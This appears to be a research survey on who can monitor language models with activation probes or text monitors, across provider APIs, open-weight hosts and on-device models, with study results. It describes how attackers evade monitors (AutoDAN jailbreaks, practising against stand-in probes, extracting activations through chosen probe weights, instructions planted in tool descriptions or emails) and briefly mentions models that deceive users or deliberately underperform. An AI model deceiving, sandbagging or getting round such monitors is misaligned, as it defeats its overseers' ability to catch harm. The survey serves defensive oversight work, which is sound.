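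Replay looked better at catching harm early. As Qwen3-4B's responses unfolded, the rolling-window probe caught 58.7% of the harmful ones with 5.8% false alarms, while Qwen3Guard caught 59.9% with 8.3%. But the probe's advantage may come from the extra text. A further experiment tested whether Qwen3-4B's reasoning could be used to predict if the answer that followed would be harmful. The best replayed probe had an AUROC of 0.696. Text monitors did no better than chance when they saw only the prompt, but reached 0.672 and 0.649 when they could also read the reasoning. With the reasoning, they were also better than the probe at telling harmful from safe answers to the same prompt, with AUROCs of 0.708 and 0.798 against 0.597. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from seeing the reasoning, whether through a probe or as text.

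Replay can still work as a safeguard. Guan and colleagues tested it on a 14-billion-parameter model whose safety training had worn off after further fine-tuning. Holding back each response until the replayed probe had scored it cut the success rate of their attacks from half to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. In a separate comparison on a smaller model, blocking with Qwen3Guard worked as well as blocking with the probe on one type of attack and better on the other.

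The computation and memory this requires are hard to justify. Qwen2.5-32B needs about 28 trillion operations to process a typical conversation from these tests, compared with 7 trillion for the fine-tuned text monitor and 3.4 trillion for Qwen3Guard. Its weights take up 64 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, so a customer who chose an API to avoid running GPUs would have to run one anyway.

A more basic limitation is that the activations are the reader's, not the API model's. The reader receives only the text of the conversation, so a replay is an elaborate form of text monitoring. If an API model deliberately gives a wrong answer, the reader gets that answer but not the computation that produced it. Oldfield and colleagues got good results with recomputed activations by rerunning the same model, which an API customer cannot do.

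The tests also favoured replay because the reader was larger than the models it checked and came from the same family. A customer of Claude or GPT-6 would be using a weaker, unrelated model to read a stronger one. Replay makes most sense for a customer who already runs an open-weight model and has a well-tested probe for it.

### Verdicts from the provider

A provider can run the monitor itself and return only the verdict. This avoids most of the problems with sharing activations, since a verdict takes up almost no space and reveals little about the model. Anthropic and OpenAI already return some verdicts.

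When a safety classifier stops a request to one of Anthropic's recent models, the API returns the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category. The categories are cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. The refusal can arrive before the model has written anything or partway through a response. The customer can have the API retry the request on another Claude model, and the response then includes the name of the model that answered.

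OpenAI returns more detail, but from a monitor that reads only text and images. A customer can request moderation scores with a response, and gets a number between 0 and 1 for the prompt and the output in each of 13 categories, such as harassment and self-harm. The scores arrive only after the model has finished, so they cannot be used to stop a response partway through. OpenAI could return a probe's score in the same way, but customers notice its activation classifiers mainly through interruptions. According to OpenAI, the API can cut a response short and give "content_filter" as the reason. For GPT-5, OpenAI says organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests get errors and a warning email, then lose access if they continue, usually after seven days.

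A customer who relies on these verdicts can't tell whether a probe produced them or how many attacks the monitor misses. An ordinary response from Claude also doesn't show which classifiers ran, so the absence of a flag is ambiguous. OpenAI's moderation feature returns an error if a check fails, so the customer knows that no score exists. Anthropic's billing gives a rough hint about false alarms, because Anthropic charges for refusals before any output only in categories where it measures few false alarms. It doesn't charge for such refusals in the cyber category, which suggests that harmless security work triggers that classifier more often.

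A customer can test the monitor from outside by regularly sending a fixed set of harmless requests and watching for a change in the refusal rate. Sending harmful requests would be more informative, but it could get the customer's account suspended.

A bigger problem is that the categories mostly describe misuse by people. None covers a model that deceives its user or deliberately underperforms, where monitoring activations could add the most to monitoring text. A bank that uses an AI agent may care more about whether the agent is hiding a mistake than about whether a client is asking for malware.

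A provider could train probes for its customers. The customer would supply labelled conversations, and the provider would run them through the model, fit a probe and return its results on later traffic, without revealing the activations. But the provider would have to limit what it returned. If customers could choose a probe's weights and see exact scores, they could set the first weight to 1 and the rest to 0, then undo the sigmoid to read the first number of the activation. If each activation had 8,192 numbers, 8,192 such probes would recover all of them. The provider could make this much harder by fitting the probes itself, returning flags instead of scores and capping the number of probes.

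### What the deployer can still control

The deployer can best intervene just before the model acts. When Claude calls a tool that runs on the deployer's systems, it stops and waits for the deployer's software to run the tool and return the result. Before running the tool, the software can check the request, refuse it or ask a person to approve it. This works whether or not anyone can tell what the model intended. For example, a deployer can prevent an agent from sending payments by not giving it permission to send them.

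A deployer can't approve each action before it happens when the tools run on the provider's machines. With web search, for example, Anthropic's server can by default go through up to ten rounds of tool use in one request before it pauses. A deployer that wants this control is therefore better off running the tools itself where it can.

The deployer can use text monitors to check prompts, responses and tool calls, and can hold back a response until the check is complete. The provider's free monitor may leave gaps. For example, OpenAI's moderation checks the arguments an agent sends to a tool and the results that come back, but not the tool's name or description. It would miss a malicious instruction planted in the description, so a deployer that uses other companies' tools needs a separate check. The moderation scores can also shift when OpenAI upgrades the underlying model, and if they do,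 the deployer has to reset its thresholds.

Logs help a deployer investigate what got through. They should record the full text, the tool calls, the stop reason, any refusal category and the model that answered, which may differ from the one requested. OpenAI also recommends sending a scrambled identifier for each end user with every request. OpenAI can then trace misuse to an individual user, which makes the whole organisation less likely to lose access.

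A deployer that needs to read activations will have to use an open-weight model, at least for its most sensitive work.

### What the end user can do

The end user of a product built on an API sees only what the deployer chooses to show, which may not include the refusal category, the log-probabilities or even the name of the model. The user can still check important claims against other sources, refuse to approve an agent's actions and keep a copy of the conversation. Pasting a response into a different company's model gives a crude text monitor, but it also shares the conversation with that company.

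Users can also challenge a mistaken block. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks someone's harmless requests, it asks them to send its support team the exact message, the model, the time and, if available, the request ID. A person using another company's product may not have the request ID, so the deployer can display it with the error message.

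## Who can monitor an open-weight model?

Anyone who runs a copy of an open-weight model can read its activations, which an API does not expose. This could be a company with its own servers, a host that sells access to others, or a private person with a rented GPU. The developer cannot read the activations of copies it does not run. Whoever runs a copy can decide whether to monitor it, and most would first have to train a probe.

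### What the developer gives up

A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer does not know how many copies exist or how people use or modify them. Bau (2024) points out in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* that the developer also can't take the model back. Bau's example is Stable Diffusion, an image model that people used to make child sexual abuse material. So many people had copied the weights that its developer, Stability AI, had no practical way to undo the harm.

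A developer can publish a probe with the weights. This would help deployers, since the developer probably knows the model best and may have the best labelled data. But the model works just as well without the probe, and anyone can load the weights into software that leaves it out. A licence could require people to run the probe, though the developer could not see who complied.

A monitor on an open-weight model therefore protects whoever runs the model from their own users and from the model's mistakes, but it does not stop someone who downloads the model to misuse it.

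| Party | Activations | Trained probe | Software | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, after release | Only from its own copies | Can train one and publish it | Cannot install it on other people's machines | None over other people's copies |
| Company running the model itself | Yes | Usually has to train one | Controls the serving engine | Can block responses, tool calls and users |
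| Commercial host | Yes | Needs one for each model it serves | Controls the serving engine | Can refuse requests and close accounts |
| Host's customer | By rerunning conversations on a second copy | Can train one on that copy | Cannot usually change the host's engine | Controls its own product |
| Private person | Yes, with enough hardware | Usually has to train one | Can use free tools | Controls only their own copy |

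### Companies that run the model themselves

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) shows how a company can build an internal-state monitor from public components. Tatsat and Shater, who work at the British bank Barclays, wanted to determine, before an AI agent acts, whether it needs a tool and how risky its next action is. They used two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, with public sparse autoencoders for each. Their training data came from a public NVIDIA collection of multi-step agent tasks.

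At each step, the researchers averaged the activations of the last 32 tokens before the agent acted. They passed the average through a sparse autoencoder and trained two probes on the resulting features. One probe predicts whether the step requires a tool. The other predicts whether the next tool call is low-risk (such as looking something up), medium-risk (such as writing a file) or high-risk (such as sending an email or deleting an account). For comparison, they also trained probes directly on the activations.

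| Accuracy on held-out steps | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, sparse-autoencoder probe | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool needed, plain probe | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Risk level, sparse-autoencoder probe | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk level, plain probe | 94.0% | 96.3% |

The plain probes were more accurate on both tasks, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the sparse autoencoder because a reviewer can see which features led to a warning. Several of the strongest risk features concern passwords and logins, which are plausible signs of risk. The strongest features for tool need mostly concern numbers and formal language, so that probe may rely partly on surface cues.

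The risk figures are less impressive than they look because 876 of the 987 tool calls in the GPT-OSS test were low-risk. A monitor that always answered "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time. The sparse-autoencoder probe caught 49 of the 69 high-risk calls. The risk labels also depend on which tool the agent calls, so a deployer's software could look up the risk level by the tool's name when the request arrives, before running the tool.

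The tool-need probe could add more, because that software can't check a call the agent fails to make. In 760 held-out tasks, GPT-OSS skipped the tool on 34% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions. But in the main held-out test, the probe also flagged 23% of the steps that needed no tool, so a deployer would get many false alarms.

Tatsat and Shater then tried the probes, without retraining, on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. The tool-need probe was right on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. The reported error rates imply that about 88% of the steps required a tool, so always answering "yes" would have done at least as well. The risk probes were right less than half the time. In one trading task, the GPT-OSS risk probe gave an 84% probability that looking up account information was high-risk.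 Some of the risk probes' errors may come from the labels, since Tatsat and Shater had to use rough rules to fit the new tools into their old risk categories.

The study shows that a bank's staff can build pre-action probes for an agent. It does not compare the probes with a text monitor that reads the same context, so it does not yet show that the bank should prefer them to cheaper checks.

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, runs probes in production to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents, so that it can remove these details before further processing. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, published by Goodfire, describes the system, which the two companies developed together. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

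Rakuten's probes read Llama 3.1 8B rather than the model that answers the user. Llama is smaller, runs alongside the main model and receives the same messages. A company with only API access to its main model could use this kind of replay too.

Rakuten did not want to train on its customers' personal data, so the team trained on synthetic messages and tested on real ones. Probes that used a sparse autoencoder performed better on the real messages than plain probes, the opposite of the held-out results at Barclays. Goodfire suggests possible reasons, including the large gap between synthetic and real messages and the amount of Japanese text, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. The best probe had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when the team prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data. The probe cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much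 as Claude Opus 4.1, for comparable accuracy.

However, a fine-tuned text classifier built on a much smaller model matched the probes at marking the exact boundaries of each item, and did better when partial matches counted. So the probes' main advantage for Rakuten is convenience. Once the second model is running, the company can add a probe for another kind of content at almost no cost and without affecting the existing ones.

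### Hosts and their customers

A company that hosts open-weight models can access their activations and controls the inference engine, but it may serve dozens of models and many customers' fine-tuned versions of each. A probe must be trained separately for each model and checked again for each fine-tuned version, whereas a text monitor works on all of them without retraining. The host also has less power over customers than the developer of a closed model does, because a customer it refuses can take the same weights to another host.

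A host could also pass activations on to its customers. A closed provider's main reason to refuse is to protect its model from copying. That reason does not apply to an unmodified open-weight model, because anyone can download it and compute the activations. Serving software does not fully prevent this, since vLLM can already save activations for prompts, as Schmitt-Ulms describes.

At least one company has sold something close to this. In 2024 Goodfire began offering Llama 3.3 70B through an API that gave customers access to the features of a sparse autoencoder, which they could use to classify text or change the model's behaviour. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the features, some because they were inactive and others because they were harmful. Most of the harmful ones were linked to graphic descriptions of crime. A customer building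 a misuse monitor might have wanted the harmful features. By February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated the API.

Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, also has an API that returns feature values for any prompt a user sends to Llama 3.3 70B. The API is useful for testing an idea, but it does not monitor conversations on another company's service. There is little public evidence that the large commercial hosts return activations to customers or run internal-state monitors on the open-weight models they serve.

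The customer of such a host can still download the same weights, feed the recorded conversations through its own copy and run a probe on that, which a customer of a closed model cannot do. Oldfield and colleagues found recomputed activations nearly as useful as live ones, but the customer may not know exactly what formatting or instructions the host added to the text. It also has to pay for a second pass through the model, so it might check only a sample of conversations or those that a text monitor has flagged.

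### Private people and shared tools

An individual has full authority over their own copy but little labelled data and often too little hardware. Small models can run on a laptop or phone, but Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of its time, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than the combined memory of ten H100 GPUs. Some monitoring software is free, including the library that Khatri describes, but it comes without trained probes.

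Released sparse autoencoders fill part of this gap. Goodfire has published autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and Tatsat and Shater used Google's Gemma Scope for Gemma. Neuronpedia lets people search more than 50 million features and other directions by meaning, or find the ones that respond most strongly to a piece of text. Someone who wants to detect talk of passwords can start from an existing feature, but they still have to check with labelled examples that it responds to the right things, and then set a threshold. A released autoencoder is made for one model, and often for a single layer, so it may not work on a fine-tuned version.

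For very large models, researchers can use NNsight, an open-source Python library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a public service that runs open models for research. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues built them because most interpretability research studied models far less capable than the best ones. Their paper, *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), surveys 184 papers and reports that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

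Reading an activation with these tools works as follows:

1. The researcher writes ordinary Python code that names a model, a prompt, a layer and the values to save.
2. NNsight does not run the code immediately. It records the operations as a graph that shows where each one connects to the model's own computation.
3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which already has the model loaded, divided among several GPUs if necessary.
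4. NDIF runs the model and carries out the researcher's operations at the right points.
5. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save.

The researcher's code can include a probe, so NDIF can return a single score instead of thousands of numbers. The code can also change activations. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues raised three values inside Llama-3.1-8B, the model completed "The truth is the" with "lie". Many researchers share each loaded model, which saves them the cost of running their own.

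The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF through a $9 million award to Northeastern University, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-OSS 20B among the available models. Access is free but limited to education and research users who have a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Anyone in the world can run NNsight on their own hardware.

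A team could use NDIF to collect activations and train a probe for a model it can't afford to run, but it would then need a host willing to run that probe on live traffic. Khatri notes that NNsight can't stop an individual request, so it can't replace monitoring software. Bau hopes that services built like NDIF will eventually host closed models too, with limits on outgoing data that would make copying the weights very slow. Outsiders could then study a closed model's activations without having a copy of the model.

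### Fine-tuning and stale probes

Fine-tuning is one of the main reasons to choose an open-weight model, but it is also the kind of update most likely to spoil a probe. Duan has studied this in the most detail, training linear probes on both Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting high-stakes situations, detecting personal information, and judging whether a prompt that looks unsafe really is. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained it five times on different samples of the data.

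Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation. The other seven used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Duan trained three sets of added weights, one each for following instructions, safety and removing personal information, and tested each set both as a separate add-on and merged into the model's weights. The seventh update, QLoRA, applied safety training to a quantised model. Some quantised versions of Gemma were not available, which left 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training sample.

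Quantisation lowered the probes' median AUROC by at most 0.006, and no probe fell below 0.70, Duan's threshold for an unusable probe. LoRA lowered the median by about 0.037 and QLoRA by 0.057, and about one in seven probes became unusable. The damage was almost the same whether Duan kept the additions separate or merged them into the model, so the change to the model caused it, not the way Duan served the model. QLoRA did the most harm in the middle layers, where teams often place their probes.

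The damage also depended on what the probe was looking for. These figures cover all twelve updates:

| Probe's task | Median AUROC before | Median change | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 4% |
| Truly unsafe prompts | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 0% |

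Detection rates can fall substantially at the strict thresholds that real monitors use, even when AUROC changes little. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an update reduced the detection rate by 10 percentage points for the typical harmful-request probe and by almost 12 points for the typical high-stakes probe.

The information itself mostly survived. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Fine-tuning had moved the information to a different direction, where the old probe no longer looked. This is why Duan could repair the probes without new labels:

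$$p = h(A\,a')$$

Here $a'$ is an activation from the updated model, $A$ is a table of numbers that converts it into the old model's coordinates, and $h$ is the original probe. To find $A$, Duan ran the same prompts through both versions of the model and chose the $A$ that best matched the new activations to the old ones.

Suppose a probe reads only the first number of a two-number activation, and fine-tuning swaps the two numbers. A prompt that used to give (3, 1) now gives (1, 3), so the probe reads 1 instead of 3. Comparing the activations from enough prompts before and after the update reveals the swap, even if nobody has labeled which prompts are harmful, and $A$ reverses it.

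Duan tried this on 216 combinations, of which 111 needed repair. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the results far exceeded it. AUROC for the personal-information probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and the probes for harmful requests also returned to their original level. The probes got much worse when Duan deliberately mismatched the prompts or used a random conversion, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

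Each conversion applies to a whole layer, so a deployer with ten probes on one layer would need to fit only one. The deployer needs activations from both the original and the fine-tuned model to fit it. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can download the original again, but a customer whose host does the fine-tuning and keeps the resulting weights may not be able to collect both sets of activations.

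Duan also trained a program to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before the update. When only 30% of the probes could be checked, using the predictions to choose them caught up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods did. This could help a host with hundreds of fine-tuned versions decide which probes to check first, although Duan does not recommend it as a replacement for testing.

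The study covers only two fairly small models. It does not include fine-tuning that changes all the weights, which might do more damage than the fine-tuning it tested. It also did not test whether the old thresholds still give the intended false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim found that thresholds can fail even when AUROC barely changes, so a deployer should reset the thresholds after a repair as well.

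### Keeping part of the monitor secret

If anyone can download a monitor, an attacker can test prompts against a private copy and send the real service only the ones it doesn't flag, so the host never sees the failed attempts. Keeping an ordinary probe private does not help much if the underlying model is public, because the attacker can train a similar probe.

Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, propose a monitor with a secret part. An ordinary probe looks for a direction that the model already uses to represent harm. In their method, the host instead picks a random direction $w$ using a secret key. It then fine-tunes its copy of the model so that activations point along $w$ when the response is harmful and away from it when the response is harmless. A further term in the training keeps the model's output close to the original's.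 To check a response, the host measures the angle between each token's activation $a_t$ and the secret direction:

$$c_t = \frac{a_t \cdot w}{\lVert a_t \rVert\,\lVert w \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if $w$ and the activation point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The monitor averages the results over the response, giving later tokens more weight, and flags the response if the average passes a threshold. For example, if $w$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (3, 4), the result is 1. An attacker who guessed (0.8, −0.6) for $w$ would get 0 for the same activation and learn nothing from it. In a real model with thousands of numbers per activation, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles.

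Aremu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, with thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each monitor missed under AutoDAN, an automated search for prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. For the second column, the attackers also practised against a stand-in for the monitor, such as a probe they had trained themselves or a watermark with a different key.

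| Monitor | Missed, ordinary attack | Missed, attack practised on a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

Practising helped attackers a lot against the ordinary probe but not against the watermark. Attackers who practised against four keys at once did no better on a fifth. A sensible attacker would not practise if it made the attack worse, so the watermark should be expected to miss 68% of these attacks, not 37%. That is still most of them, though fewer than the 93% the ordinary probe missed. The watermark missed between 34% and 67% on three simpler kinds of attack, and the ordinary probe did better on one of them.

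The fine-tuning also lowered the model's scores by 1.7 percentage points on school mathematics tests and 2.2 on programming tests. Its scores on general knowledge tests changed little.

The tests assume that the attacker never learns whether the monitor flagged a response. This fits a host that silently records flags for later review. A host that visibly blocks responses would reveal the monitor's decision on each one, and Aremu and colleagues did not test an attacker who could use this information. They also acknowledge that monitoring hidden from users could become opaque surveillance unless the host discloses it.

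The method suits a host or deployer that starts from a public model and keeps its fine-tuned copy private. Developers cannot use it to attach a monitor to weights they publish, because anyone with the watermarked weights could estimate the secret direction by comparing activations from harmful and harmless responses, or run the model without the check.

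## Who can monitor a model that runs on a phone or laptop?

A model that runs on a phone or laptop computes its activations on the user's own hardware, but the user often can't read them. If the model is part of the operating system, only the company that makes the system can add an internal-state monitor. If an app includes its own open-weight model, the app's maker can add one, as can someone who runs such a model directly on a laptop. Probes suit these devices because they need very little memory or computation. Deciding who should see a flag is harder, because the flag may be about the device's owner, and reporting the owner to a company would break the promise of privacy that draws people to on-device models.

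### Models built into the operating system

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a model with about 3 billion parameters that apps can call through Apple's Foundation Models framework. In June 2026 Apple announced a successor of the same size and a 20-billion-parameter model for its most capable devices. Android apps can use Gemini Nano, which runs inside a system service called AICore. In both cases the app sends a prompt and gets back text, structured data or a tool call. Neither Apple's *What’s new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) nor Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists activations among the things an app can read.

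Apple and Google both check what goes into the model and what comes out. According to Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), the input check covers the app's instructions, prompts and tool calls, and the output check is meant to catch harmful answers even when a prompt gets past the input check. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) describes similar filters on Gemini Nano's prompts and results. Google (2025) calls these filters "input and output classifiers".

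The checks are more likely to use text than activations, since Apple mentions "language-specific guardrail models", which suggests separate models. But neither company rules out a probe on the prompt's activations, which would also count as an input check.

A probe would be awkward to maintain on these models, for reasons that don't apply to a text classifier. Google adapts Gemini Nano to particular uses with LoRA, the kind of fine-tuning that Duan found often spoils probes, so it would need to test the probe on each adaptation. It would also need a probe for each of the three generations of the model in use on different devices. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model uses between 1 and 4 billion parameters at a time, depending on the task, and selects many of them according to the prompt. A probe that works with one selection might not work with another.

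### What an app learns from a block

When Apple's guardrails block something, the app receives an error. Developers have complained about false alarms in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. One found that a test version of the system blocked "What is the capital of France?" but answered the same question about Gondor, a fictional country. The next version fixed this. Another said the guardrails blocked more than half of their prompts about camping. An Apple employee recommended a permissive setting for tasks such as summarising news and described it as a way to "turn the guardrails off". The model itself may still refuse under this setting. Apple says it reduced false alarms in iOS 26.4 and was making further improvements for iOS 27.

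Google's error codes are vague as well. One means that a request "doesn't pass certain policy check". Another covers any problem in processing the response, which Google says may be due to safety filtering, so the app can't always tell a safety block from a technical fault. Google's overview doesn't mention a setting that turns the filters off, and it makes developers solely responsible for the safety of their apps.

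The lack of detail can be a safety problem. In *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, the maker of an app that asks people why they want to open social media says many of its users struggle with their mental health. The app asks Apple's model whether the user seems to be in deep distress, so that it can offer crisis support. The guardrails often block the response, which leaves the app unable to tell whether to offer help. An error that gave the reason for the block might have been enough for the app to decide.

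An app can add its own text monitor. Apple suggests a list of forbidden keywords or, for developers with the expertise, a trained classifier. Prompting the built-in model to check its own conversation is easier, but the text has to fit within the model's limit of 4,096 tokens in iOS 26, or 8,192 on newer devices with iOS 27. On Android, each check also counts towards the app's usage quotas, one of which limits battery use, and AICore rejects requests from an app that isn't in the foreground.

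Google's interface also offers embeddings, and an app developer could train a small classifier on them. The classifier would need little compute, but it would monitor only text, because the embeddings represent text that the app submits and not what the model computed while answering.

Apple also announced in June 2026 that it would open-source the Foundation Models framework, the code that apps use to call a model. This does not include the built-in model's weights, so it would not let developers compute the model's activations themselves.

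### Open-weight models that an app brings

An app developer who needs a probe can use an open-weight model instead. In iOS 27, the same framework accepts other local models through one package for Core AI (Apple's new system for running custom models) and another for MLX (an open-source library for Apple's chips). The rest of the app can stay largely the same, but the developer would have to add the probe to the code that runs the model.

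How easily a programmer can read activations depends on the software that runs the model. llama.cpp, a popular engine for running models on laptops, lets a program register a function that receives intermediate results as the engine computes them. The function can pick out one layer's output and score it. With MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework, the model is ordinary Python or Swift code, so a programmer can edit it to return an activation along with the token scores. Apple's chips also share one memory between the main processor and the GPU, which avoids the slow transfer between the two that limits monitoring tools on server GPUs.

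LiteRT, Google's engine for running models on phones, loads a file that contains a fixed set of operations. An app normally reads only the outputs that the file declares. A debugging option can keep intermediate values, but not for the parts of the model that LiteRT runs on a specialised chip.

Many phones have a neural processor, a chip that runs models quickly and uses little power. A compiler prepares the model for this chip in advance. To save time and memory, it merges neighbouring operations, keeps intermediate results in the chip's own small memory and lets later results overwrite them. Only the declared outputs reach memory that the app can read, so a hook in the app can't read the intermediate results.

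The app's maker can solve this before compiling the model, either by declaring the chosen activation as an extra output or by building in a probe that returns a single score. For a model such as Llama-3.2-3B, whose activations have 3,072 numbers, the extra output adds about 6 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number, or 184 kilobytes per second at 30 tokens per second. The maker can then update the probe with a file of a few kilobytes. Building in the probe moves less data, but the maker would usually have to compile and distribute the model again to change it.

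Either method requires the original model and the tools to convert it. Apple provides Python tools that convert PyTorch models for Core AI, according to MacRumors' *Apple outlines major AI and developer tool updates* (2026). Someone who has only the compiled file probably can't add an output.

A device also usually handles one conversation at a time, so the monitor doesn't have to work out which activations belong to which customer, as it would on a server. The Hugging Face Transformers version of Khatri's library processes one sequence at a time and can stop a response before the model generates the next token.

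### Why a probe suits a small device

The main alternative to a probe is a guard model, a second language model that reads the text. The table gives rough figures for a 3-billion-parameter model and the monitors an app might add to it, assuming four bits per weight for the language models and four bytes per weight for the probe.

| Component | Memory for weights | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
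| Main model, 3 billion parameters | 1.5 GB | 6 billion |
| Guard model, 8 billion | 4 GB | 16 billion |
| Guard model, 4 billion | 2 GB | 8 billion |
| Guard model, 1 billion | 0.5 GB | 2 billion |
| Linear probe | 12 KB | 6,000 |

A guard model with 4 billion parameters would need more memory than the model it checks. Because memory is scarce, Apple keeps its 20-billion-parameter model in flash storage and loads only the parts it needs. Flash is too slow to supply new weights for every token, so the system selects weights when it processes the prompt and changes the selection only occasionally. A phone without enough memory for both a main model and a guard model would also have to load from flash each time it switched between them. At 2 gigabytes per second, loading the 4-billion-parameter guard model would take a second.

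All apps share the vendor's model and its safety checks, so the checks take up space on the device only once. An app that includes its own model also needs space for its own guard model.

The probe must also use much less battery power, since it does about a millionth of the arithmetic. But how much it would save on a phone is unclear. Khatri measured probes on a laptop, and the earlier comparisons of probes with guard models used servers. None of them measured battery use.

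With a cascade, the phone could load the guard model only for conversations that the probe flagged. If the probe flagged 5% of conversations, the guard model would do about a twentieth of the work, although it would still take up 2 gigabytes of storage. An offline phone can't send conversations to a larger model, so it may have to use a very small guard model. Judging by McKenzie and colleagues' cascades, that model would probably need fine-tuning.

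Phones also run models at reduced precision. This is a smaller concern, since quantisation rarely harmed the probes in Duan's tests.

### Who should see a flag?

Who can monitor a model on a phone or laptop depends on whom the monitor protects. Suppose a phone's assistant summarises an email that contains hidden instructions to forward the owner's messages. The owner wants the monitor to detect this, and the phone can wait for the owner's approval before it sends anything, so no outside reviewer is needed.

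A laptop owner who is trying to misuse the model, however, can remove a probe from an open-weight model or run another copy without one. A built-in model is harder to tamper with because the operating system protects it, but the vendor can do little beyond blocking the response. Google's AICore keeps no record of prompts or outputs and can't connect to the internet directly, according to Zhang and Couque. Downloads go through a separate open-source component. Google therefore has no stored conversations to review, so a person can keep rewording a blocked request without anyone noticing.

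Vendors could change this by having the phone report flags. Most reports would probably concern harmless conversations, for the same reason as on a server, and they would expose text that people had reason to think would stay on their phones. People are already wary of software that scans their content. After Google added SafetyCore, an Android service that classifies content on the device, it had to explain that the service classifies specific content only when an app requests it through an optional feature (Lakshmanan, 2025, *Google Confirms Android SafetyCore Enables AI-Powered On-Device Content Classification*).

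Apple asks developers to voluntarily report problems with its built-in model. In the forum thread, its employee asked for prompts that had wrongly triggered the guardrails, along with the language and region, which affect how the guardrails behave. This is a reasonable way to find false alarms, because developers annoyed by them have a reason to write in. It works poorly for finding misuse that the guardrails missed, because someone who got the harmful answer they wanted is unlikely to report it.

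A vendor could learn how often its monitor raises flags without learning who triggered them. In randomised response, a simple method from survey research, each phone flips a virtual coin. On heads, it truthfully reports whether its monitor raised a flag that day. On tails, it flips again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If a share $r$ of phones had a flag, the expected share that reports "yes" is:

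$$q = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{r}{2}$$

If 251,000 of a million phones report "yes", $q$ is 0.251, so the vendor estimates that 0.2% had a flag, give or take about 0.1 percentage points. A "yes" from one phone is weak evidence of a flag, because phones without a flag also report it a quarter of the time. If an update tripled the flag rate, the vendor could notice and reset the threshold, but it couldn't find out what any of the flagged conversations contained.

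The maker of an app with its own model can have the app send out any data that the law and the app store's rules allow. Khatri's library can keep flags in a file on the device or send them to a server. By default, it removes the prompt's text before sending, and it reports the activations' size and number format instead of their values. An employer that manages its staff's laptops could use such reports with proper authority, but it should tell the staff what it collects.

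### Requests that leave the device

Some tasks are too demanding for a phone. For these, developers can switch an app from the on-device model to a larger one on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's cloud service, by changing one line of code (Apple, 2026). Apple designed the service so that even its own staff can't see users' requests.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that run only software Apple has approved and signed, and that delete a user's data after returning the response. Staff can't log in to them remotely. The servers have no general logging system, so only measurements that Apple has specified in advance and audited can leave them. Requests carry no information that identifies the user, and a relay run by another company hides the user's internet address.

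Apple could still build a probe into the approved software. The probe could read activations on the server, block a response and return an error to the phone. The server could then delete the activations along with the rest of the request's data. Apple could also include the number of flags among its approved measurements. But it could not read a flagged conversation, connect it with the same person's earlier attempts or suspend that person for misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on some of these steps for their most serious cases, whereas automated checks on Private Cloud Compute would have to be accurate enough to work without them.

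Apple has not said whether its servers run a probe. Outsiders have a better chance of finding out than with an ordinary API, because Apple publishes every production version of its server software and its devices send data only to servers running a published version. A researcher could examine that software for a probe, though this would probably take skilled reverse engineering.

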